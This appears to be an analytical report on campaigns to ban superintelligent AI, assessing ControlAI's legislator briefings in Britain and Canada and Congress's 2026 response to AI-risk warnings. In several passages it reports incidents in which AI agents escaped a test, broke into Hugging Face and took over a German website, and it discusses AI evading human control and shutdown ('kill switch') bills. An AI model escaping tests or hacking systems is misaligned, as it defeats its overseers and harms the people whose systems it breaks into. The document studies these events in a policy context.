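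The signatures are still some evidence of what legislators believe. Legislators know that colleagues, journalists and opponents will see their name beside the word "extinction", and staffers had warned ControlAI that this would put everyone off. A legislator who thought the idea ridiculous would have little reason to sign. Most signatories probably think the risk is worth taking seriously, but a signature doesn't show whether they put it at 1% or 50%.

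Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who signed the statement and now helps to lead the campaign, shows how mixed a supporter's aims can be. She told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that the world faces "a far more existential risk" than Britain's dependence on foreign AI, which is much clearer than anything in the statement. But when she described success, she began with "serious and significant investment in UK sovereign AI capabilities" and then added formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Such investment is compatible with a ban if Britain funds only safer kinds of AI, but a government could easily take up the investment and forget superintelligence.

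Refusing to sign is even less informative. Ministers have to support government policy in public, so they can hardly sign a statement that presses the government to act. Others may agree with the statement but avoid signing campaign statements on principle, or dislike ControlAI's longer-term aim.

A signature also doesn't show that a briefing changed anyone's mind. Viscount Camrose, who signed, was the UK's AI minister when the country hosted an international summit on AI safety in 2023. Lord Clement-Jones, another signatory, had chaired a House of Lords committee on AI several years earlier. Both men almost certainly knew the arguments already. ControlAI may have given them a convenient way to express an opinion they already held, which is still useful to a campaign.

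The Canadian statement is more demanding, calling on Canada to negotiate an international agreement to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI, with checks on whether other countries comply. Signing it commits a legislator to a specific and fairly drastic policy. García Martínez writes that ControlAI began with the milder request in Britain because it wanted legislators to understand the problem first, and that its conversations there have since moved towards a prohibition.

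### How much the conversion rate can show

Suppose that 23 of the first 70 parliamentarians signed. The formula for the margin of error used earlier for British MPs, without its last term, gives:

1.96 × √(0.33 × 0.67/70) ≈ 0.11

The range is therefore about 22% to 44%. It reflects only how much the result could have varied by chance if García Martínez had met another 70 people of the same kind. It doesn't account for differences between people who accept a briefing and people who don't, so it can't show what would happen if ControlAI briefed all of Parliament.

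The rate seems to have risen quickly afterwards. If by May 2026 ControlAI had briefed 150 parliamentarians who weren't already supporters, a 48.5% rate would mean about 73 had signed. Subtracting the first 23 signatures leaves 50 from the next 80 people, or just over 60%.

García Martínez had improved her briefing by then, which could explain part of this rise but should not be credited with all of it. Some of the people she met early on may have signed after May 2025, which would make the later briefings look more effective than they were. Her later audiences were probably also friendlier, because supporters had introduced more of them. New supporters could also see that others had already taken the risk of signing.

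The 48.5% figure rightly excludes people who signed without a meeting or before their meeting started, so the briefings produced fewer signatures than the total suggests. lgonza writes that the 125 signatories "came from 160+ meetings". If all 160 were first meetings with one unconvinced parliamentarian each, a 48.5% rate would give about 78 signatures, leaving 47 people, more than a third of the list, who signed in some other way. That remainder would be smaller if many meetings included several parliamentarians, and larger if some were follow-ups or meetings with staff alone.

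lgonza attributes roughly five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. ControlAI also invites MPs and peers to add their names by email, without asking them to attend a briefing. Some of the remaining signatories probably followed a colleague's example. If that colleague had signed because of a briefing, the briefing deserves some indirect credit, but nobody has published the data needed to trace these links.

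ControlAI says it began by contacting every UK legislator, of whom there are roughly 1,700 at Westminster and in the devolved legislatures. If about 78 of them signed after a briefing, that is about 5% of those contacted. Most of the others never heard the argument, so their not signing doesn't mean they rejected it. But predicting that half of Parliament would sign once ControlAI has met everyone assumes that legislators who ignored several emails would respond in the same way as those who agreed to a 45-minute briefing.

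To measure the effect of the briefings, ControlAI would need a comparison group of similar legislators whom it hadn't briefed. It could create one by randomly choosing which legislators to invite first. Suppose it invited 300 of 600 legislators now and the rest in six months. In the first group, 60 accept and 27 of them sign, and another three sign without a meeting, for a total of 30. In the second group, nine sign during the six months because of the news or their colleagues.

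The conversion rate would be 27 out of 60, or 45%. But nine people in the first group would probably have signed anyway, so the invitations produced only 21 extra signatures. If all of these came from people who attended a briefing, the briefings increased signing among attendees by 35 percentage points (21 out of 60). The comparison should include everyone invited and everyone on the waiting list, because comparing only attendees with the waiting list would bring back the selection bias that the random choice was meant to remove.

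Few legislators would sign an unfamiliar statement unless asked, so many of ControlAI's signatures probably depend on contact with its staff, but they may not depend on the explanation of how AI works or the examples of scheming models. ControlAI could test this by sending some randomly chosen offices only the statement and a request to sign it, and offering others a full briefing. If the two groups signed at similar rates, the briefing would be adding few signatures.

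Signatories also talk to colleagues. If those briefed first persuaded legislators on the waiting list, the difference between the groups would shrink and the briefings would look less effective than they were. Researchers could partly deal with this by randomising whole committees or regional groups of MPs. ControlAI plans to work in every G7 country, so it will soon be working in several parliaments where hardly anyone has been briefed and an experiment would be easy to start. An anonymous survey of both groups a few months later would also show whether beliefs had changed, which can't be determined from signatures alone.

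### Comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza tries to put the 125 signatures in context by comparing ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. The post concludes that ControlAI's speed is "at or near the top" of the group, achieved with only about three full-time staff briefing UK politicians.

The campaigns counted different things. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected them from local councillors, so neither count is a good comparison. Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, counted members of parliamentary groups, which people can join without endorsing any particular policy. For the campaigns that recruited MPs, counting only MPs is fairer. About 47 MPs had signed ControlAI's statement by May 2026.

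| Campaign | MPs | Period | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 | 1 year | 87 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature law | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |
| ControlAI | about 47 | 16 months | 35 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against net zero policies | about 50 | 3 years | 17 |

ControlAI is level with Zero Hour on this measure and well behind two of the others. It looks faster in lgonza's post because its total includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures. lgonza also counts from December 2024, but García Martínez writes in her second post that ControlAI began briefing parliamentarians and asking them to sign in September. Counting from then would reduce its rate to about 28 MPs a year.

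The post also seems to miscalculate the share of parliamentarians that ControlAI has reached. lgonza puts it at 8.9%, which implies a total of about 1,400 parliamentarians. That is roughly the membership of the Commons and the Lords alone, but 32 of the 125 signatories come from elsewhere. Adding the 279 seats that the devolved legislatures had at the time lowers the share to about 7.4%.

lgonza has a good reply, which is that ControlAI started with a much harder subject. When Zero Hour began, Parliament had already passed a climate law, adopted a net zero target and declared a climate emergency. The People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman, a sympathetic press and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament, and hardly any legislator in the world had publicly endorsed a warning about extinction from AI. lgonza also chose well-known and fairly successful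 campaigns, which makes the comparison tougher for ControlAI.

But a new subject can also make signing easier. Most MPs and their parties already had a position on Europe in 2011, so an MP who signed the People's Pledge might anger the party whips, who manage how MPs vote, or half of their constituents. Few parties had a position on superintelligence in 2025, and no organised group was asking backbenchers not to sign. If AI becomes a normal partisan issue, as it has begun to in American elections, some of this early support could fade. Support can also shrink when MPs lose their seats, which is the main reason the Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs at its peak to 49 after the 2024 election.

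The best reason to be cautious is that signatures are only a means to political change. The government included a climate bill in its programme 18 months after the Big Ask began, and the bill became law two years later. The People's Pledge contributed to a referendum. lgonza acknowledges that ControlAI has achieved nothing comparable. The comparison suggests that a small team can find parliamentary supporters efficiently, but it can't show that briefings convince them or that their support will lead to a law.

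### Experiments with state legislators

Two American experiments used random assignment, so they provide better evidence of cause and effect than ControlAI's figures. Neither dealt with extinction.

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested which emails attract legislators' attention. Working with an AI think tank, the researchers emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Some offices received a story about AI, some received expert information, and a control group received only background about the think tank. The researchers also varied whether the message emphasised technological competition or the ethics of AI. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to search the results afterwards for something impressive.

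According to the researchers' summary in the Living Library, one story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on a story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended a webinar.

Expert information increased engagement by 28% compared with the control group, and stories increased it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories were as effective as expertise, even on a technical subject. These are relative increases and may be small in absolute terms. For example, if 5% of the control group had engaged, a 34% increase would raise that to only 6.7%.

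Whether a message emphasized ethics or competition made no difference to engagement, so advocates who worry that talk of an arms race will push legislators towards building superintelligence faster may not need that argument to get a meeting. The messages worked better in states with less experience of AI policy, which fits García Martínez's experience that legislators who knew little about AI were often glad to hear about it. They also worked better in more professional legislatures, which typically have longer sessions and more staff. This suggests that having staff to read emails helps.

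A staffer might click on a story about a wrongful arrest out of curiosity, without agreeing with it, and never mention it to the legislator. The experiment supports the way advocates try to get attention, but it provides almost no evidence about how a briefing affects people's opinions.

Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, came closer to testing that. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, he describes working for a couple of years in the legislature of an unnamed Southern state. He worked for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, where he prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met about 75 legislators. He chose at random who would receive information about each bill, so he could see whether the information changed a legislator's position on it.

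The interview presents his findings as an optimistic account of legislators, who do respond to policy information. It also describes how legislators take cues from their best-informed colleagues. When those colleagues change position after a briefing, others can follow without attending one.

This makes ControlAI's claims more plausible. If ordinary briefings can change positions on real bills, some of the people who signed after meeting García Martínez probably did so because of the meeting. Cue-taking also fits her account of support spreading from colleague to colleague once the campaign had enough supporters. It would explain how briefings could lead even people who weren't briefed to sign.

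Zelizer, however, briefed legislators on behalf of a group inside the legislature, while she represented an outside campaign that few people had heard of. His legislators were considering bills they might soon have to vote on. She was asking about a technology that doesn't exist yet, and leading scientists disagree about how dangerous it would be. A legislator can absorb the likely effects of an ordinary bill in a few minutes, but may need much longer to form a view on whether machines could escape human control. The effect might therefore be weaker for extinction risk, but it might also be stronger, because legislators who have never thought about a subject have no position to defend.

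Cue-taking also has a drawback, because it spreads the opinion of whoever is best informed, who on this subject may have heard only one side. If a trusted MP signs after a one-sided briefing and ten colleagues follow, the campaign gains eleven signatories, but only one of them has considered the argument.

### What followed in Britain and Canada

Some signatories have taken further action. García Martínez reports that in December 2025, MPs called for a prohibition on superintelligence in debates and newspaper articles. In January 2026, peers discussed superintelligence in two House of Lords debates, one of them on an international moratorium. They repeatedly asked ministers about the government's plans, including whether it would consider a ban. By May, a Commons committee had approved a debate on the risks of advanced AI.

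On 18 March 2026, a group of MPs proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Unlike a debate, which only puts a minister on the record, an amendment can change the law. This one would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one that threatened large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or severe harm to human life. It would also require the government to report on what might cause such emergencies, including the development of superintelligent AI.

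The Labour MP Alex Sobel, who had signed ControlAI's statement, drafted the amendment with the group's input. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru sponsored it with him, including at least two other signatories, John McDonnell on the left of Labour and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne. Even if all eleven had signed the statement, they would make up less than a quarter of the MPs who had. MPs are evidently more willing to sign a campaign statement than to sponsor a change in the law, although ControlAI may not have asked every signatory to sponsor the amendment.

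lgonza writes that this was the first time Parliament had "considered" such powers, but the same post says that the Commons had not yet considered the amendment by early May. In September, Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi* described British legislators as having recently tried to add a shutdown requirement to a cybersecurity bill. On its own page about its UK work, ControlAI also describes the amendment as a proposal, one that more than ten MPs support.

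Sobel went further on 8 September, when he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. According to Mynet, ControlAI drafted the bill, which would give the government powers to monitor and restrict systems that might lead to superintelligence and require it to seek a global treaty against superintelligence. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that this was the first such bill in any country.

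A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Their request is better evidence of commitment than the original statement because it endorses a specific and much stronger policy. If all 70 were among the 93 Westminster signatories of that statement, about three-quarters of those signatories had accepted the case for a ban. The share would be lower if some of the 70 had not signed the statement.

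The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Mynet thought the bill was unlikely to become law. A backbencher's bill rarely passes without the government's help, even if many colleagues sign a letter about it.

The evidence that ControlAI's briefings made a difference is strongest for the wording of the proposals. According to ControlAI, the amendment defines superintelligent AI by three abilities: threatening a country's security without human direction, evading human control and destabilising international relations. The amendment's wording, as ControlAI quotes it, matches the definition in the group's Canadian statement. The group clearly influenced what Sobel put before Parliament, whatever he believed before he met ControlAI.

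It is harder to say whether he would have acted without ControlAI. He might have found another group to help him, or proposed something milder. But the same MP led both the amendment and the bill, so much of the campaign's legislative activity depends on one person. Wasil similarly concluded that finding a few useful allies in his Washington meetings probably mattered more than the average reaction.

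The dates help separate the effect of the briefings from that of the news. The Lords debates and the March amendment came before the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, so neither event can explain them. But García Martínez mentions other influences from that period. Sexualised deepfakes had made the harms of AI harder to ignore, and rapid progress had made the subject feel more urgent. Even without briefings, these developments would have interested some legislators in AI regulation, though probably not in a moratorium on superintelligence.

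Events probably had a larger role in September. Mynet reports that the Hugging Face attack did a lot to raise legislators' awareness of the risk. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects the British and American bills with growing fear that AI will escape human control. The day before Sobel introduced his bill, Stuart Russell told a Westminster audience, including some MPs, that there was a serious chance of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. An MP who signed the letter to Burnham that month might have been responding to a briefing from a year earlier, to Russell, to the attack or to all three. Earlier briefings may have mattered most because they ensured that a draft bill and a group of supporters were ready when the news arrived.

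ControlAI claims that its work led to a series of Canadian parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Miotti and Connor Leahy testified, as did Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. All of these organisations campaign for strict limits on advanced AI. The witness list is good evidence that the campaigners gained access to the committee, but it doesn't show what the members concluded. A committee may invite witnesses because it agrees with them, wants to question them, or needs to fill a panel.

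Briefers can also lose access when a government changes. ControlAI had briefed the British prime minister's office by February 2026 and says it presented a full draft bill there. But Burnham became prime minister that summer, so the officials and advisers who attended the briefing may no longer be advising him.

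## How the warnings and incidents of 2026 affected Congress

Members of the US Congress sounded much more worried about AI at the end of September 2026 than at the start of the month. The change was faster than any that a briefing campaign had produced. It began when a researcher resigned from Anthropic, although the attack on Hugging Face had been public since July. By early December members had written several detailed bills, but Congress had not passed any of them.

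### A quiet summer

In July OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then reported similar incidents with its own models.

Congress showed little urgency. Irwin (2026) wrote in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* on 4 September that politicians were focused on other matters. The same day, Reuters revealed that other OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in May, and that OpenAI had known for weeks.

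A few members had started work, however. The Indian Express reports that in July six House members from both parties proposed compulsory security audits for the most powerful models. The same month John Thune, the Senate majority leader, told Reuters about a planned bill on "catastrophic risks". HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) reports that a bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, which would make developers build in a kill switch, had been in committee since July.

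### The week of Coxon's resignation

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic after four months, giving up his shares. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Several Anthropic employees backed him in public, including Hubinger with his estimate of over 10%. By Friday dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to Solender (2026) in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*.

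Members of Congress responded in very different ways. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted a new regulator like those for nuclear energy and aviation. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked for urgent talks with China about safety testing. Senator Josh Hawley gave Sam Altman until 1 October to answer 16 questions, and told him that a Senate subcommittee Hawley chairs was investigating the Hugging Face attack. The following Monday, Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate Democrats, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of advanced models, AI-enabled cyberattacks and China's access to chips.

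Most of these people had made the same arguments before. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had announced their ban on superintelligence before Coxon resigned. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported that in April Sanders had brought American and Chinese scientists together to discuss what he called an "existential threat". Hawley had been asking for a law for months. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026) quotes him as saying in the spring, "There needs to be legislation on this." Schumer's idea dated back to at least July 2023, when about 70 senators attended a classified AI briefing. Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A 'Candid, Wake Up Call,' Schumer Says* reported that he called it a "candid, wake up call". The briefing did not lead Congress to pass a law on advanced models.

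Moran also repeated his earlier mix of views, writing that "we need AI to flourish" and asking for prudent policymaking to reduce the risks. Luna did not name a particular danger or a remedy, so the request is harder to classify.

Other members had also changed their views, though not all of them that week. In 2023 Lieu wasn't sure that AI posed extreme threats, and he later wanted to know what harm a law was meant to stop. But by July 2026 he was sponsoring the kill-switch bill, and in September he told CNN that if people couldn't turn off rogue AI, they might as well go to an island and "wait for the apocalypse". Amy Klobuchar, who had asked Amodei and Russell about faked videos and telephone scams in 2023, was now writing a bill on catastrophic risks with Thune and Ted Cruz.

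Cruz changed his tone more than most. He had chaired the hearing on winning the AI race, but on 9 September he told *The View*, "This is scary stuff." He also shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that donate to liberal causes, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Cruz may well have found the technology frightening while distrusting Coxon.

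Klobuchar said the bill that she, he and Thune were discussing would require developers to work with government experts to test their models. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce it within a week. According to IAPP, people close to the talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was the main reason for the bill. But Thune had described such a bill in July, so the resignation can at most have sped it up.

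The bill also seems to address a different risk from the one Coxon had warned about, which was systems that nobody could control. It mainly concerned AI-enabled nuclear and biological threats, which are forms of misuse. Testing might catch both kinds of risk, depending on what the government tests for, but the senators hadn't published the bill's text by the middle of September.

Some Democrats weren't alarmed. The senior Democrat on one House or Senate committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. This legislator still supported a select committee on AI because it would save their staff the work of learning about the subject, so support for such a committee is weak evidence that a legislator fears AI.

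### The private briefing of 16 September

Sanders invited senators from both parties to a private briefing of about an hour on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). He chose three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*).

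This protected senators from a sales pitch, but it also left them with two speakers out of three who had campaigned or warned publicly about AI for years, and no scientist with LeCun's views to answer them. Cotra could at least describe an event she had examined herself.

House members also attended, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator there, according to HuffPost Greece, which cites NBC News. Because this was a briefing, not a hearing, nobody testified under oath or kept an official record. Outsiders know about it only from what participants told reporters.

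Geoffrey Hinton warned Congress that it had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to put safeguards in place. He said that AI was now designing better AI, and that this would get out of control unless people slowed it down. He added that researchers used to expect superintelligence in 30 to 50 years, and that many now expect it in a few. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reports that he called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl". The comparison makes sense if he meant that the attack was an early warning, but unlike Chernobyl, it killed no one.

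Senator Elizabeth Warren said afterwards that little time remained to gain real control over AI agents. Kennedy said the danger was that AI would stop being a tool and improve itself until it became an independent species. Sanders said members felt a growing urgency, according to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*.

A few hours later, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers of advanced models to build in a way to shut them down. He asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. His fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked the bill by objecting. Kennedy admitted the bill was imperfect but said his colleagues would never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts", according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To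 Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*.

Hinton's briefing probably didn't give Kennedy, a conservative Republican, the idea for his bill, though he made his attempt within hours of it. He already had a finished bill, and The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own 'Kill Switch'* had described his plan, and opposition to it from both parties, before he made the attempt. Sanders had also announced his ban before the briefing, and he introduced it a week later.

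The briefing looks like a clear example of selection bias. Sanders invited everyone, but hardly any Republican senators came, and the two attendees who took the most visible action already had legislation prepared. The briefing may have strengthened their resolve or given them better arguments, but it can't show whether an hour with Hinton would change the mind of a senator who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

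### The case for restraint by Congress

President Trump rejected the warnings. When a reporter asked on 10 September whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, he said he had none, but that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it didn't win AI. Four days later he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also called the fears "a hoax".

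House Speaker Mike Johnson said he supported guardrails, but thought companies should be responsible for safety and that Congress shouldn't panic. On CNN he warned that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". KPCW's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) also quotes him ruling out a moratorium for the same reason. He proposed that Congress meet with the leading executives instead.

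Johnson's argument depends on three claims: that a lead in AI brings great military and economic power, that American rules would slow American companies, and that China would keep developing AI regardless. If all three are true, a pause by the United States alone would give China an advantage and might not make anyone safer, since the most advanced systems would be built elsewhere.

Some commercial evidence suggests that the competition is close. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the delivery company DoorDash planned to keep sensitive work with an American AI provider but send routine analysis to Chinese models because they were much cheaper. An expert it interviewed expected more large companies to do the same. DoorDash's plan shows that customers will switch because of price, but it doesn't show that safety rules would make them switch.

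The argument is much weaker against testing than against a pause. Trump himself said the United States was ahead "by a pretty good period", which suggests it could accept a modest delay and keep its lead. Sanger and Volz describe a voluntary 30-day federal review of new models. Making such a review compulsory might postpone each release by a month, but researchers could keep working during it, so the country's technical lead would shrink by less than a month.

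Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, challenged the premise that China is the main opponent. He told the New York City Council in October that there was a "reasonably high chance" that American companies were building an adversary at home, an AI with goals that conflict with people's. If he is right, the winner of the AI race would be the first to face that danger. If the chance is tiny, Johnson's priorities make more sense. They therefore disagree largely about how likely the danger is, and Johnson didn't give an estimate.

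People who fear AI also disagree about China. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, both attacked the AI companies at a Future of Life Institute conference on 15 September. But Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips, laboratories and investors, according to The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment*. Convincing a nationalist that AI is dangerous could make an international agreement harder to reach.

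Paul argued that if Congress acted before it understood the technology, it could kill innovation and set the country back by decades. "Decades" seems exaggerated for a rule about off switches, but he had a point about the procedure. Kennedy was asking the Senate to approve a technical requirement without committee scrutiny, on the same day as a one-sided briefing. A shutdown rule might also fail against agents that had copied themselves to other people's computers, a problem a committee could have examined.

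On the other hand, Congress rarely acts too quickly. When members returned on 14 September, the House had four working days left before the election. Leaders' objections to emergency action would be more persuasive if they had scheduled ordinary legislation, but Johnson gave no sign that he was planning a broader law on AI.

Other Republican legislators may have kept quiet that month because they agreed with Trump or because they were reluctant to cross him. Sanger and Volz report that some administration officials wanted to do more about AI safety but were afraid of getting ahead of Trump, and that his attitude also influences his party.

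### When companies asked for more than leaders would accept

On 9 September, the day after Coxon's announcement, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that the company would also support state safety laws, work on standards with rival laboratories, and help build global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". Three days later, Amodei published his essay on pacing, which Altman and Musk quickly endorsed.

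Johnson trusted companies to police themselves even though some of their chief executives said they needed outside rules. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, told Solender that "everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated". He was exaggerating, since Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism".

Even OpenAI's position was less clear than Lehane's post suggests. On 15 September, Altman and Jensen Huang acknowledged people's concerns but argued that companies would develop the technology at a safe pace without needing regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. Altman might have meant that companies could slow down voluntarily while Congress dealt with testing, but a legislator could reasonably have wondered how much OpenAI wanted a law. Hindustan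 Times also reports that OpenAI and other companies have welcomed oversight in public but sometimes warned privately against rules they consider too burdensome.

Altman had already suggested licences to senators in 2023, so the 2026 statement's request for rules was not entirely new. Its acceptance that safety standards might slow progress was more unusual.

Companies were less forthcoming when legislators chose the questions. The New York City Council held a hearing on AI risk on 5 October. Meta agreed to attend, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Musk's SpaceXAI did not attend. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, concluded that none of the four companies could quantify the risk of something cataclysmic. Amodei had given a figure of 25%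 a year earlier, but Anthropic instead sent the head of the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. Coxon, who also testified, said humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on its current path.

Later in September, the administration reached its own agreement with the industry. Six chief executives, including Altman, Amodei, Musk and Huang, signed a voluntary accord with Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing", though he has moved some way from dismissing the risks as a hoax. Hashim and colleagues report that by December the White House's new Super Intelligence Force had given developers until the end of the year to hire outside auditors.

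### After the midterms

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. They will control committees and hearings, but they can't pass laws alone. Ending a filibuster, the Senate's main delaying tactic, takes 60 votes, so they will need four Republicans even if every Democrat agrees. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. With everyone voting, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

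The bills had become much more specific by then. Hashim and colleagues count three serious ones, and the Sanders and Casar bill is a fourth if outright prohibition is included.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would oversee or test models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing a model |
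| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities may grow |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues count. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. It would also let a federal testing centre require human oversight of AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated research. It was the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor in early December. Jay Obernolte had co-written the original FRONTIER Act but had not signed on to the revised version.

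The SAFE AI Act, the strongest of the three bills, would let the Commerce Secretary order emergency halts almost as soon as it became law, but most of its measures would take effect only 18 months later. Hinton had said Congress had about a year to act. If he is right, most of the bill's measures would come too late.

The Sanders and Casar bill is much blunter. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it covers AI that developers train with at least 10^25 calculations. Companies couldn't train or modify such systems until the new department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses people's cognitive abilities in most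 fields, or that can destroy or disempower humanity.

One of its original supporters, Yassamin Ansari, has changed her emphasis more than most members. At the House roundtable in April, she talked about the war with Iran and AI's energy use. She has since said that a pause and a ban on superintelligence should be at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1".

None of the three bills in Hashim and colleagues' count would override stricter state laws. This is a big change from the spring, when Republican senators were still arguing over how far a federal law should go in overriding them. But AP reported in December that Congress as a whole hadn't settled that question or agreed on which core ideas should go into a final law.

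They also hadn't decided who would write it. House Democrats had discussed a select committee on AI with subpoena power since before Coxon resigned. Lieu and Bill Foster met their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, about it in early September. Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, hadn't ruled it out by October, but some incoming committee leaders then lobbied to protect their own powers. In the Senate, Van Hollen supported a joint committee with the House. He lost the Democratic leadership election on 1 December to the incumbent, Schumer, who hadn't taken a public position on the idea.

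In November, George Whitesides, Beyer and Moran took a smaller step and launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which more than two dozen House members joined. They plan to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. A caucus can't issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor, so it depends on committees for both.

The votes Congress did schedule dealt mostly with other problems. In September the House planned to vote on a bill to protect households from energy costs caused by data centres. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also address those costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In early December, both chambers questioned Huang about whether restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. Johnson and Jeffries supported adding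 chip export rules to the annual defence bill. Agreement between the parties was possible on electricity bills and China well before it was possible on the risk of losing control of AI.

### Incidents, warnings, voters and briefings

The timing suggests that Coxon's warning caused much of the sudden reaction in September. Dozens of members responded even though both chambers were in recess the week he resigned, so recess alone does not explain why Congress was quiet over the summer. The attack on Hugging Face had been public for weeks without prompting a similar reaction.

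The attack still mattered, because Coxon's prediction would have been easier to dismiss if no agents had recently escaped from a test. Hawley's investigation was also about the attack, not the resignation. But he opened it in light of the new concerns about extinction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*, so the warning seems to have determined when he announced it. News of the German website had also broken only four days before Coxon's post, so some of the reaction may have been to several alarming stories in a row.

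A resignation is also a simple story about a person who gave something up, and Schiff and Schiff found that stories can attract state legislators' attention as effectively as expert information.

Public opinion does not explain the suddenness well, because most Americans already wanted slow and heavily regulated development in 2025. It probably better explains what members did next. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and the election was less than two months away. Sanders told reporters that "candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

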